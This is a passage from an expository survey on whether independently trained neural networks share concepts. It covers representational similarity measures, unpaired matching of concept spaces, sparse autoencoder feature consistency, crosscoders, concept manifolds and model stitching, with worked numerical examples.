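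They also question the correction that weakened the trend in CKA. Suppose one pair of layers has a score of 0.40 and a chance level of 0.10, and another has a score of 0.35 and a chance level of 0.32. The correction uses the highest score, 0.40, and the highest score after shuffling, about 0.32, even though they come from different pairs. This gives a corrected score of 0.12. Correcting the best pair with its own chance level would give about 0.30/0.90, or 0.33. If the highest chance level grows faster with model size than the highest score does, the correction can remove or reverse a trend.

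Shi and colleagues tested this in four families of language models. The figures below are rank correlations between model size and the highest CKA score, averaged over the vision models:

| Family | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they instead used a fixed layer, in the middle or at the end of the model, the corrected trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that whether the whole geometry converges remains an open question. But correcting each pair of layers before taking the maximum also reversed the trend for LLaMA-1, which they had not predicted. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families also had only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend.

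They also found that the size trend can depend on clipping extreme activations before comparing vectors, as Huh and colleagues had done. In the middle layers of BLOOMZ, after subtracting chance, the trends were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for the neighbour score with clipping, but −1.00 and −0.92 without it. This is one model family at one depth, but it suggests that the evidence for agreement above chance is firmer than the evidence that agreement grows with size.

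Most of the disagreement between the models' distances concerns which items are closer together than others. Shi and colleagues tested whether one space only stretches long distances more than the other, which would be fairly harmless because every item would keep the same neighbours. They fitted curves that could stretch distances but never change their order, and these explained almost none of the disagreement that a straight line had left.

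Whether distances agree can also depend on the training method. In the sparrow example, one linear map preserved all the predictions but changed which passages were close together. Similarly, distances inside a linear autoencoder, a simple network that compresses data and rebuilds it, can change without affecting its output. When Shi and colleagues trained these networks with nothing to limit that freedom, none of 48 pairs of training runs passed their tests of agreement on neighbours, distances or CKA, however much data the networks had. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, favours one arrangement, and with it pairs agreed reliably from about 4,000 training examples. Larger networks trained on images matched only some of the study's predictions.

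### Which inputs to compare

A picture can have only the neighbours that the researcher supplies. If a set of 1,024 pictures includes two cars, each may be the other's nearest neighbour in both models because nothing else is remotely similar. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested what happens when there are more alternatives. They compared the vision model DINOv2 with a version of OpenLLaMA:

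| Items available as neighbours | Score with 10 neighbours | Score with 1 neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

With millions of items, a vision model may pick a car in the same pose as the nearest neighbour, while a language model picks a caption about the same make of car. Both choices are reasonable, but they don't match, so measured agreement drops. Pairs of models that work with the same kind of data did not show this drop. Agreement between vision and language also stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the number of items, keeping it at 1 per cent of the set.

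They conclude that the models share coarse categories but arrange the items within each category differently. They also report that agreement no longer rises with language ability among newer models, and that it falls when a picture can have several valid captions.

Shi and colleagues reply that enlarging the set while keeping the number of neighbours fixed tests for finer agreement, so the lower score doesn't contradict the earlier one. When they increased the set from 256 to 16,384 photographs in their own test, the median score for vision–language pairs fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. It fell more slowly for pairs of vision models, and hardly at all for copies of the language model Pythia-410M with different seeds. This reply explains the drop, but the difference that Koepke and colleagues found remains. Two models with the same arrangement would agree at every scale, and the Pythia copies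 show that a neighbour score need not fall much as the set grows.

Both sides also use captioned pictures, which favour agreement because a caption describes what its picture shows. In Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), Alexei Efros, one of Koepke's co-authors, objects that most data has features that don't translate so easily, which is why people visit art museums instead of just reading the catalogue. Christopher Wolfram, who studies similarity in language models, asks what would happen with "some weirder dataset". Phillip Isola, a co-author of the Platonic hypothesis, replies that science looks for universals, so he finds agreement more informative than disagreement.

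Isola's preference makes sense for finding out whether models can share structure at all. It does not help someone who wants to know whether two models share a particular concept, because the answer may depend on inputs that the test left out. For example, a test that uses captioned photographs will show little about whether two models share the concept of freedom of speech.

Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that independently trained systems share a good deal of structure, but reject the conclusion that it reflects a fundamental level of reality. The shared structure might come from the training algorithms, from the way human brains process information, or from the conditions on Earth under which people produce all the data. Any of these sources could give two networks a shared concept, but which one is responsible matters for whether systems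 with a quite different history would share our concepts too.

### Matching without shared inputs

All these comparisons require knowing in advance which caption belongs to which picture. If a concept's content lies entirely in its relations to other concepts, this knowledge should be unnecessary, because concepts in the two systems could be matched by their relations alone. Symmetry in those relations can make this impossible, because more than one matching would fit equally well.

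Suppose two systems each contain the concepts north, east, south and west, arranged at the corners of a square. Neighbouring corners are 1.41 apart and opposite corners are 2 apart. There are 24 ways to pair the four concepts in one system with the four in the other, and eight of them preserve every distance. These eight correspond to turning the square by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, with or without flipping it over first. The distances alone therefore cannot show that north in one system corresponds to north in the other and not to west.

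A fifth concept may settle the matter, depending on its position. A concept at the centre is equally far from every corner, so it leaves all eight pairings. Sunrise at the equinox is due east, and if its place in the space reflects this, it leaves two pairings, because north and south can still change places. In the northern hemisphere, the summer sun rises somewhat north of east. Suppose that this concept has the following distances from the others:

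| Concept | Distance from "summer sunrise" |
|---|---|
| East | 1.12 |
| North | 2.06 |
| South | 2.50 |
| West | 3.04 |

All four distances are different, so only one pairing preserves them. But if the sunrise were only slightly north of east, its distances from north and south might be 2.21 and 2.26. A small difference between the two systems could then make the wrong pairing fit better than the right one. Real systems never match exactly, so a nearly symmetrical space is almost as hard to match correctly as a perfectly symmetrical one.

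Robert Goldstone and Brian Rogosky addressed the worry about holism in *Using Relations Within Conceptual Systems to Translate Across Conceptual Systems* (2002). Margolis and Laurence had argued that comparing one concept requires already having matched the others. Goldstone and Rogosky wrote a program that matches all the concepts at once. It has one unit for every possible pairing of a concept in one system with a concept in the other. Two pairings strengthen each other if the distance between their concepts in one system is close to the distance between their concepts in the other, and they weaken each other if they share a concept. After many rounds, the program usually settles on a consistent set of pairings.

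In their simulations, each system was a set of points, and one system was a copy of the other with random changes. The program recovered most of the correct pairings when the changes were modest, and the changes tended to reduce its accuracy less in larger systems. Information from outside the systems, such as one pairing known in advance, also helped the program match the remaining concepts. These results show that matching is possible despite the regress, but they don't show that the matched concepts have the same meaning. The simulations also ensured that a correct matching existed, since one system was made from the other.

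Researchers have since tried similar methods on trained models. Ramidi and Scharp describe work by Aho and colleagues on a simulated learner that had to choose between two ways of pairing two new words with two new pictures. It chose by comparing their similarities to words and pictures it had already paired. A fairly small number of known pairs was enough for it to do well above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. It was right about 80 per cent of the time with about 21 known pairs, and about 90 per cent with 83.

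Schnaus and colleagues matched vision representations to language representations without using any known pairs. With ten categories there are 3,628,800 possible pairings, few enough for a computer to check them all, and the best one was sometimes entirely correct. They also built an image classifier that learned its labels this way, without any labelled examples. It classified 51.1 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, where guessing would give 10 per cent. Koepke and colleagues object that such results come from small, restricted sets and do not extend to realistic collections of pictures and text.

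### Translating text embeddings

Text embedding models offer a more favourable case. They turn a passage into one vector, which a search engine, for instance, can compare with the vectors of other passages. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, trained a system to translate vectors from one embedding model's space into another's without paired examples. The two models' training vectors came from different passages, so the system never saw vectors from both models for the same passage. It learned a common space and translated vectors into and out of it.

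Jha and colleagues report high cosine similarity between the translated vectors and the vectors that the target model produces for the same passages, even when the models differ in architecture, size and training data. They also show that someone who obtained only a database of vectors could use the method to classify the underlying documents and infer sensitive information about them. So the translation preserves some of the documents' content as well as the general shape of the space.

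This is good evidence that the spaces of these models are irregular enough to fit together in roughly one way. If they were as symmetrical as the compass, the system could not have distinguished the right translation from a rotated one. The result is weaker evidence that the models agree in detail. The significance of a cosine depends on how similar unrelated passages already are. If two random passages in the target space typically have a cosine of 0.8, a translation with a cosine of 0.9 to the right passage may still be closer to a wrong one. Someone can also work out that a document is about medicine without recovering which illness it mentions.

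Huh and colleagues suggested that convergence might make translation possible without paired data, so this result fits their hypothesis. But embedding models trained on human text start with more in common than a vision model and a language model do.

### What a good overall match says about one concept

Suppose two systems each have 1,000 concepts in exactly the same arrangement, and someone pairs them all correctly except for swapping "hot" and "cold". Each system has 499,500 distances between concepts. The swap affects only the 1,996 distances between one of these two concepts and one of the other 998, or 0.4 per cent of the total. The correlation between the two systems' distances would stay very close to 1, and even closer if "hot" and "cold" had similar neighbours, as opposites often do in text. The same mistake in an unpaired translation would hardly lower its average accuracy, but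 it would cause serious errors in answers about the weather.

A low average score can also include some perfect matches. A score of 0.16 could mean that 16 per cent of the pictures share all ten neighbours with their captions and the rest share none, or that nearly every picture shares one or two.

Researchers can avoid this problem by looking at the score for the item of interest before averaging. With 1,024 items and ten neighbours per item, an item has about a 9 per cent chance of sharing at least one neighbour if the two models are unrelated, so one shared neighbour is weak evidence. The chance of sharing three or more is below one in ten thousand, so three shared neighbours would be good evidence of some relation between the models at that point, even though the other seven differ.

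However, these comparisons use whole pictures and passages, most of which involve several concepts. The caption "A robin on a frozen pond" has one vector, which may reflect robins, ponds and winter together. Two models might give it the same ten neighbours because both group it with other captions about ice. Its score would then be 1, even if the models represented birds quite differently.

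## Matching individual features between models

Many researchers have tried to compare single concepts, rather than whole captions, by pairing individual neurons or features in one network with counterparts in another.

### From neurons to dictionary entries

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li and colleagues matched individual neurons between image recognition networks. They trained several copies of one network from different random seeds and paired neurons whose activations correlated on the same images. Some neurons had close counterparts in the other copies and others did not. Groups of neurons also spanned much the same low-dimensional space in different copies, even when the individual neurons pointed in different directions within it. In their 2020 paper on circuits, Olah and colleagues proposed that similar features form in different networks generally, a claim they called universality.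 They gave examples such as curve detectors, which they had found in several image networks, but presented the claim as a hypothesis that needed far more testing.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for matching neurons in five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds. They correlated the activations of every pair of neurons over 100 million tokens of text. Only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons were universal, meaning that they consistently activated on the same inputs as neurons in other models. Most of these had a clear interpretation. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that the share of universal neurons grows during training, especially in deeper layers, and that most neurons that become universal remain so.

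The models could still have many features in common despite this low share. If the superposition hypothesis is right, a model spreads most features over many neurons, and two models can use different combinations of neurons for the same feature. Researchers have therefore compared the entries of SAE dictionaries instead.

Researchers can match features from two dictionaries for the same layer of one model by the cosine similarity between their decoder directions, because those directions lie in the same activation space. Different models have no common coordinates, so researchers have to match features by how closely their activations correlate on the same text, as *Semantic Convergence* did with two sizes of Gemma-2.

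### Two dictionaries for one network

A sensible first check on any matching method is to compare a network with itself, since it shares all its own concepts. Paulo and Belrose (2026) in effect did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. In their main experiment, they trained two SAEs on the output of the sixth MLP block of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Each SAE had 32,768 entries and used TopK, which keeps only the k most active entries for each token instead of penalising total activity. The two SAEs differed only in their random starting weights.

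Paulo and Belrose matched the entries in three steps:

1. Calculate the cosine between every decoder direction in the first SAE and every one in the second, and find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. A standard method called the Hungarian algorithm does this efficiently.
2. Do the same with the encoder vectors, which determine what activates each entry.
3. Count two entries as a shared feature only if both pairings put them together and both cosines are at least 0.7.

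By this rule, the SAEs shared only 42 per cent of their features. Two SAEs with about 131,000 entries each, trained on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, shared 30 per cent.

The rule is strict, but the low figures do not depend on its details. Most pairs were either close matches or poor ones. Pairing each entry with its nearest neighbour, instead of requiring a one-to-one pairing, gave almost the same result. Few of the matches could be accidental, because two random directions in a 768-dimensional space rarely have a cosine above 0.1.

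Some of the unmatched features seemed interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. A language model given that description could tell which passages activated the feature with about 87 per cent accuracy. The feature assigned as its match in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words, and the average cosine similarity between the two was only 0.10. But a good label is weak evidence that the model uses a feature. Heap and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, warn that high scores from automated labelling do not guarantee that an SAE has found anything the model learned.

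Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs. About 35 per cent of the features in a typical SAE still had no match in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42 per cent chance of appearing in each other SAE, only 0.58⁸, or about 1.3 per cent, would have had no match. So the features seem to divide into some that recur and others that hardly ever do.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found the same division on a larger scale. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared. Many features recurred in nearly every dictionary, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and few fell in between. The average chance of reappearing was about 75 per cent, well above Paulo and Belrose's 42 per cent. However, Gerasimov and colleagues used a different model and smaller dictionaries, and compared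 only decoder directions.

All the dictionaries in each comparison describe the same activations, so these results concern the dictionaries rather than the network. They show how often a match can fail when no concept is missing. Suppose that dictionaries for models A and B share 30 per cent of their features, while two dictionaries for A share 42 per cent by the same test. Since 58 per cent of A's features would fail to match even a second dictionary for A, the 30 per cent figure doesn't show that 70 per cent of A's concepts are absent from B. A study of two networks therefore needs a baseline from dictionaries trained on the same network with different seeds. Paulo and Belrose report that Google DeepMind started every SAE in its widely used Gemma Scope collection from the same seed, which may have helped earlier researchers to match features between adjacent layers.

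### How training choices change the figure

Paulo and Belrose found that SAE dictionaries overlapped less when they were larger or used more entries at once, and that longer training increased the overlap. Earlier studies had found that SAEs for GPT-2 shared over 90 per cent of their features, but those SAEs were smaller and were trained with a penalty on total activity instead of a fixed number of active entries.

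Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. They also paired the features of two dictionaries one to one, but reported the mean absolute cosine similarity over all pairs. This mean was 0.80 for TopK SAEs with 16,384 entries trained on the residual stream of Pythia-160M.

An average cosine of 0.80 measures how similar the paired features are, not what share of their features the dictionaries have in common. If every pair had a cosine of 0.8, all would pass a threshold of 0.7, but if half had a cosine of 1 and half had 0.6, the average would be the same and only half would pass. About 83 per cent of Song and colleagues' pairs had a cosine above 0.58, which suggests that the overlap was large. However, they chose the settings for each type of SAE to maximise consistency, so 0.80 is what careful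 tuning can achieve rather than a typical result.

Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs the most consistent, whereas Paulo and Belrose found them less consistent than SAEs that penalise total activity. The studies differ in tuning, dictionary size and the part of the model they examined, any of which might explain the conflicting results.

Song and colleagues support their preference for TopK with a theorem. Suppose that every activation vector is an exact sum of k dictionary entries, each multiplied by some weight, and that no two different sums of this kind give the same vector. Then enough examples determine the dictionary completely, except for the order and scale of its entries. "Enough" in the version they use is

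k × C(n, k)²,

where n is the number of entries and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. For 16 entries with three active at a time, this is 3 × 560² = 940,800 suitable examples. For 16,384 entries, still with only three active, it is about 1.6 × 10²⁴, far more than any body of text could supply. The requirement is sufficient but not necessary. In a simulation with 16 true features, TopK SAEs learned from only 50,000 examples and still recovered the features with an average cosine of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for the standard kind. But the theorem cannot guarantee that SAEs for a language model will agree, particularly since they never rebuild its activations exactly.

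In another of their simulations, the data contained 80 true features and each SAE had 160 entries. The learned dictionaries matched the true features with an average cosine similarity of 0.95, but matched one another at only 0.77. An SAE with more entries than there are features can represent one true feature by several similar entries, and different runs did so differently. Someone who saw only the learned dictionaries might conclude that the runs had found different features, although nearly every true feature was in both dictionaries.

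The share of features that match also depends on the amount of training data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) used Paulo and Belrose's rule to compare SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one SAE design on Gemma-2, the share of matched features rose from 2 per cent with 5 million tokens to 29 per cent with 50 million. The SAEs trained on the smaller samples still reconstructed the model's activations nearly as well as the one trained on the full data, so two SAEs can perform about equally well at reconstruction while sharing few features.

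At 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder pairings agreed on a partner for 67 per cent of the features, but most of these partners were not similar enough to pass the threshold. Agreement without that similarity can be misleading. In one example from another SAE design, it matched a feature for medical words such as "cancer" with a feature for mathematical expressions and code. In two of the three pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the matched features also have the same position in both dictionaries. This would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random weights, which suggests that they shared starting weights and that independent runs might agree even less.

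The features that don't recur are mostly minor. Song and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.51 for the least frequently active features and 0.96 for the most frequently active. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, unstable features tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of their automated descriptions, compared with 11 per cent for stable features. Removing unstable features also damaged the reconstructed activations far less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for their lower activity. A count that weights every feature equally therefore understates how much important structure two dictionaries share.

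### Dividing the same content differently

Even important features can fail to match if two dictionaries divide the same content differently. The simplest case is feature splitting, as when a larger SAE has two features for "bank" and a smaller one has only one. A one-to-one pairing must then leave one of the two unmatched.

In feature absorption, a specific feature takes over some of the inputs of a more general one. Suppose that a model represents female words by a direction f, and what is special about the name "Lily" by a direction l at right angles to it. Both directions have length 1. The activation vector is f for "she" and f + l for "Lily", and two dictionaries can rebuild both vectors exactly:

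| | First dictionary | Second dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | f and l | f and (f + l)/√2 |
| Active on "she" | f, at strength 1 | f, at strength 1 |
| Active on "Lily" | f and l, each at strength 1 | (f + l)/√2 alone, at strength √2 |
| Total activity on "Lily" | 2 | 1.41 |

SAE training favours the second dictionary because it needs less activity and fewer active entries. But its "female" feature does not activate on "Lily", so someone interpreting the model might wrongly conclude that it does not treat Lily as female. Similarly, Paulo and Belrose mention that a feature for words starting with L can fail to activate on "lion" because "lion" has its own feature.

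Comparing decoder directions would hide this difference. The two "female" features have the same direction, so their cosine similarity is 1. The two "Lily" features have a cosine similarity of 1/√2, or about 0.71, which just passes a threshold of 0.7. The dictionaries therefore seem to match completely, although one "female" feature responds to "Lily" and the other does not.

A related problem, composition, affects features that are independent of each other, like colour and shape in Smith's example. In a version with two colours and two shapes, the model adds a direction for the colour to one for the shape. SAE training again favours the dictionary with less activity, which here has one entry for each combination, such as "blue square", instead of separate entries for blue, red, square and circle.

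The cosine between "blue" and "blue square" is again about 0.71. A researcher using a threshold of 0.7 could report that all four entries match, while one using 0.75 would report that none do. Neither report would describe the dictionaries well, because they contain the same information divided in different ways. If the objects also came in two sizes, the cosine between "blue" and "small blue square" would be 1/√3, or about 0.58, which is below both thresholds.

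Comparing one feature with several can often detect such cases. In the version without sizes, the activation of "blue" on any object is exactly the sum of the activations of "blue square" and "blue circle", divided by √2. A researcher who finds no match in B for a feature of A could therefore check whether a few of B's features together predict its activation. She would need to keep the number of features small and test the prediction on new text, because with thousands of features to combine she could fit almost any pattern by accident.

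In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) argue that no size of SAE gives a canonical list of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and made up of features that do not break down further. They found that small SAEs were incomplete, because adding certain features from a larger SAE improved how well a small one rebuilt the activations. To test whether the features of large SAEs break down further, they trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. It rebuilt many of these directions from simpler parts. For example, a feature for Einstein broke down into features for scientists, Germany and famous people.

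If the same network supports several lists of features, the number of features it shares with another network depends on which lists the researcher happens to have. This makes it difficult to use features as Lormand's units. Lormand's account of partial sharing can still work if the researcher treats each list as one description among several, much as Barez and colleagues advise, and asks whether one network's features can express what the other's express.

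### Training one dictionary on two models

Instead of matching two finished dictionaries, researchers can train a single dictionary on both models. The best-known version is the crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic described in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). Both models read the same token and produce activation vectors h_A and h_B. The crosscoder turns the two vectors into one list of activations z, then rebuilds each vector from z with a separate decoder. In the basic version, training minimises the average of

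‖h_A − D_A z‖² + ‖h_B − D_B z‖² + λ Σ zᵢ(‖aᵢ‖ + ‖bᵢ‖),

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the directions of entry i in A and B, and the sum runs over all entries. Decoder directions in an ordinary SAE usually have length 1, but here their lengths can vary. If aᵢ and bᵢ are about equally long, researchers count entry i as shared. If bᵢ has a length near zero, they count the entry as exclusive to A.

This avoids the pairing problem because each entry has a direction in both models from the start. But the penalty in the formula can hide shared features.

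First, the penalty can remove a feature from a model in which it is weak. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length 3 to B's activations and one of length 0.4 to A's, and λ = 1 and zᵢ = 1 whenever the concept is present. The best length x for A's direction minimises (0.4 − x)² + x. As x increases from 0, the penalty rises faster than the error falls, so the best length is 0. The same calculation for B gives 2.5. The concept therefore appears exclusive to B in the crosscoder, although A also represents it.

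Second, the penalty is no lower for one shared entry than for two exclusive ones. An entry with directions of length 2 in both models has a penalty of 2 + 2 = 4 at strength 1. Two entries that are always active together, one with lengths 2 and 0 and the other with lengths 0 and 2, have the same total penalty and rebuild the vectors equally well. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues identified both problems when comparing a base model with its chat version, and reduced them by limiting the number of active entries instead of penalising total activity.

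With such a limit, one shared entry uses one place and two exclusive entries use two, so training favours sharing. This can make features look shared when the models differ. In the earlier example, features a and b responded to the same six passages, but a seventh, about the company Twitter, activated only b. A crosscoder might merge them into one entry, leaving a small error in the rebuilt vector for A on the seventh passage. The entry's lengths would indicate that the models share a feature, but would not show which passage they differ on. The crosscoder also calculates z from both models' vectors, so an entry can become active because of B alone and still contribute to the rebuilt vector for A.

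Universal SAEs address this last problem. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan et al., 2025) introduced them and trained one on several vision models. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all use the same list of entries. At each training step, one model's encoder produces the activations, and each model's decoder rebuilds that model's vector from them. Researchers can therefore run each encoder separately and check whether an entry is active on the same images in every model. Such an entry is better evidence of sharing than one with equal decoder lengths in a crosscoder.

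A shared entry is still not conclusive evidence of a shared concept, because training pushes A's encoder to use anything that helps predict B's vector. If A represents feathers, B represents birds, and every bird in the training pictures has visible feathers, one entry could serve for both. Pictures of plucked chickens and feather pillows would separate the two concepts. Both methods also require giving the two models the same inputs, or inputs that someone has already paired, so they depend on an anchor as much as the earlier comparisons did.

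### Concepts that occupy a curve

All these methods assume that a concept corresponds to one or a few directions. Some concepts seem to occupy a curved region instead, which Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) call a manifold in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*. In a Llama model, they found smooth manifolds for ages, temperatures, days of the week and colours. The days form a cycle, and the colours lie on a bowl-shaped surface whose two dimensions are hue and lightness. Nearby points have similar meanings, and moving the model's activations gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" changed its output smoothly.

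An SAE can represent a curve in two main ways. It can use a small, fixed group of entries whose activations vary along the curve, or it can use many entries that each respond to one stretch of it, which Bhalla and colleagues call tiling. They report that trained SAEs tend to mix the two, leaving the curve in fragments that are hard to recognise from single features.

Suppose a model places the twelve months evenly around a circle, 30 degrees apart. One SAE has three entries, pointing at January, May and September, and another has three pointing at March, July and November. Either set can rebuild every month with at most two entries active. February is a mixture of January and May in the first SAE, and of March and November in the second. The closest entries from the two sets are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine of only 0.5, so none of them match. An interpreter would give all six entries different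 labels, although both SAEs represent the same circle.

The result changes if each SAE has twelve evenly spaced entries. Every entry is then at most 15 degrees from an entry in the other SAE, with a cosine of at least about 0.97, so they all match. The model's representation of the months is the same in both cases, and only the number of entries has changed.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that curves like this may explain why features vary between seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues' geometric results are consistent with that. The unstable features from different seeds lay in much the same region of activation space, even though their individual directions differed. Li and colleagues had observed the same pattern with neurons in 2015. But the region had an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768, and even a random subspace of that size would contain about 60 per cent of a typical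 vector's squared length. Sharing such a region is therefore much weaker evidence of a common concept than sharing a circle of months. Many of the unstable features also seemed to concern spelling and punctuation, where there is no obvious reason to expect a curve.

Curved concepts also bear on the worry that features may not be countable. Grindrod replied that we would not expect a meaningful feature halfway between salt and air conditioning. But February is halfway between January and March, and there is always another temperature between any two. For these concepts, a holist would have to describe a network of relations among regions rather than among a countable set of nodes.

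When researchers know what structure to look for, they can test for it without a dictionary. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) does this for numbers. Language models tend to represent numbers partly by periodic patterns, especially with periods of 2, 5 and 10. A pattern with period 10 gives 3, 13 and 23 the same value, so it carries information about the last digit. The study found such patterns in transformers, recurrent networks and older kinds of word vectors, despite their different designs and training. But a linear readout could separate, for example, even numbers from odd ones in only some of these models.

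Two models could both show a period of 2 in how they represent numbers, while only one of them makes it easy to tell whether a particular number is even. Suppose that in the other model, a number's position along some direction is 0.1 if it is even and −0.1 if it is odd, plus a random amount between −1 and 1. Averaging over a thousand numbers would show a clear difference between even and odd, and therefore the period of 2. But someone who guessed that a number is even whenever its position is above zero would be right only 55 per cent of the time.

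## Testing sameness by intervention

Features in two models can match closely on every input and still affect the models' outputs differently. Suppose models A and B each have a direction that activates on plural nouns, and the two activations correlate perfectly over a large body of text. In A, later layers use this direction to choose between "is" and "are". In B, later layers ignore it and use a second direction that also tracks whether the noun is plural. Setting the first direction to zero would make A write "the birds is" but would not affect B's verb agreement. More text would not reveal this difference, because the direction and the verb vary together in both models.

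Researchers can use two kinds of intervention to test whether two networks share a concept. They can replace part of one network's activity with the corresponding part of the other's and check whether the receiving network still works. They can also move a direction from one network to the other and check whether it has the same effect there. Both methods need a map between the activation spaces, so researchers must also determine how much of any success is due to the map.

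### Connecting two networks

Model stitching replaces a network's whole activation vector at one layer. A stitched network consists of the early layers of one trained network (the sender), a connecting map, and the later layers of another (the receiver). The researcher trains only the map, then measures how well the stitched network performs. Its output for an input x is g_B(T(h_A(x))), where h_A(x) is the sender's activation vector, T is the map, and g_B represents the receiver's later layers.

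Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi proposed a version of this test in 2015 to study when two representations are equivalent. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) developed it into a general tool and applied it to networks with the same design but different random seeds or training. They argued that it can lead to qualitatively different conclusions than similarity measures do.

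The reasoning is that if a simple map is enough to connect two networks, they must encode information in a similar way. A complicated map would not support this conclusion, because it could solve the task itself and pass the answer to the second network. Bansal and colleagues therefore used very low-capacity connecting layers, meant only to align the two networks' representation spaces.

Even a fairly simple map can be misleading. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) connected layers at different depths of small image networks and found that a late layer of the sender could feed a much earlier layer of the receiver with high accuracy. They suspect that such maps produce vectors that happen to give similar results, rather than reproducing the ones the receiver normally has at that layer.

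In an invented example, the receiver has one feature for pointed ears and one for long whiskers, and outputs "cat" if their activations add up to more than 2. Its own vectors for three cats are (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 3). The sender's late layer reduces every picture to a single number, 1 for a cat and 0 for a dog. A linear map that turns 1 into (2, 2) and 0 into (0, 0) makes every answer correct, although the stitched network no longer distinguishes ears from whiskers.

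One safeguard is to compare the map's output with the receiver's activations as well as checking the answers. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) compares stitching with direct matching, which fits the map to the receiver's activations by least squares. In the example, direct matching would also send every cat to (2, 2), the average of the three vectors, but the remaining error would show that the sender's layer has lost the differences among cats.

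Another safeguard is to test the map on concepts not used to fit it. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) fits a rotation on some of the concepts that two models share, then uses it to move steering vectors for other concepts from one model to the other. It compares the effects of these vectors with those of random directions and of vectors moved by a rotation fitted on deliberately mismatched concepts. If the mismatched rotation worked equally well, the correspondence between concepts could not explain the success.

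Stitching is a more informative test at earlier layers than at the last one. When two models have equal outputs, linear identifiability already guarantees a linear map between their last layers under the diversity condition, so a successful stitch there adds little evidence.

### Which features carry over

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, connected the middle or later layers of language models of different sizes. For each pair of models, they trained two affine maps (multiplication by a matrix plus a constant vector), one from the smaller model to the larger and one back. They trained the maps to reproduce the target model's activations and to undo each other, but not to predict the next token. They then measured the average next-token loss, which is lower when a model gives the correct token a higher probability.

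| Pair | Smaller model alone | Larger model alone | Smaller into larger | Larger into smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues describe the stitched models as close to the originals. This seems fair for GPT-2, where feeding the smaller model into the larger gives about the same loss as the smaller model alone. It is generous for Gemma-2, where the stitched model does worse than either original. The loss rises from 2.36 to 3.28, which means the typical probability of the correct token falls by a factor of e^0.92, or about 2.5.

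Mapping the smaller model's activations into the larger model's space and back raised the loss by less than 1 per cent. This result is more evidence about the maps than about the models, because the test uses none of the larger model's layers and training rewarded the maps for undoing each other.

The same maps make it possible to apply the smaller model's SAE to the larger model. One maps the larger model's activations down, runs the SAE, and maps the result back up. This avoids matching two dictionaries, which can differ even between two training runs on the same network. The transferred SAEs did better than random ones but clearly worse than SAEs trained on the larger model. One reason is that they can detect features only within a subspace with as many dimensions as the smaller model has.

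To find out which features transfer well, Chen and colleagues divided them into structural and semantic features. They had a language model rewrite sentences to change their content but keep their structure. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". A feature for the last comma in a list counts as structural because it is active on both sentences, while a feature for food counts as semantic because it is active only on the first.

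Chen and colleagues multiplied each feature's activation by its direct effect on the logit of the token that came next, then scored the feature by correlating the results between the two models. In the GPT-2 pair, structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either well or badly. They suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions mostly for more specific meanings. But they acknowledge that this score is only correlational, so it has the weakness that interventions are supposed to remove.

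They did intervene on one feature of GPT-2 small. This feature turns off an attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, by making it attend to the marker at the start of the text. After they moved the feature to GPT-2 medium, removing its contribution to one head reduced that head's attention to the marker, as in the smaller model. But they also found the moved feature activating attention in the larger model, a new role that seems to oppose the first and that they call somewhat mysterious.

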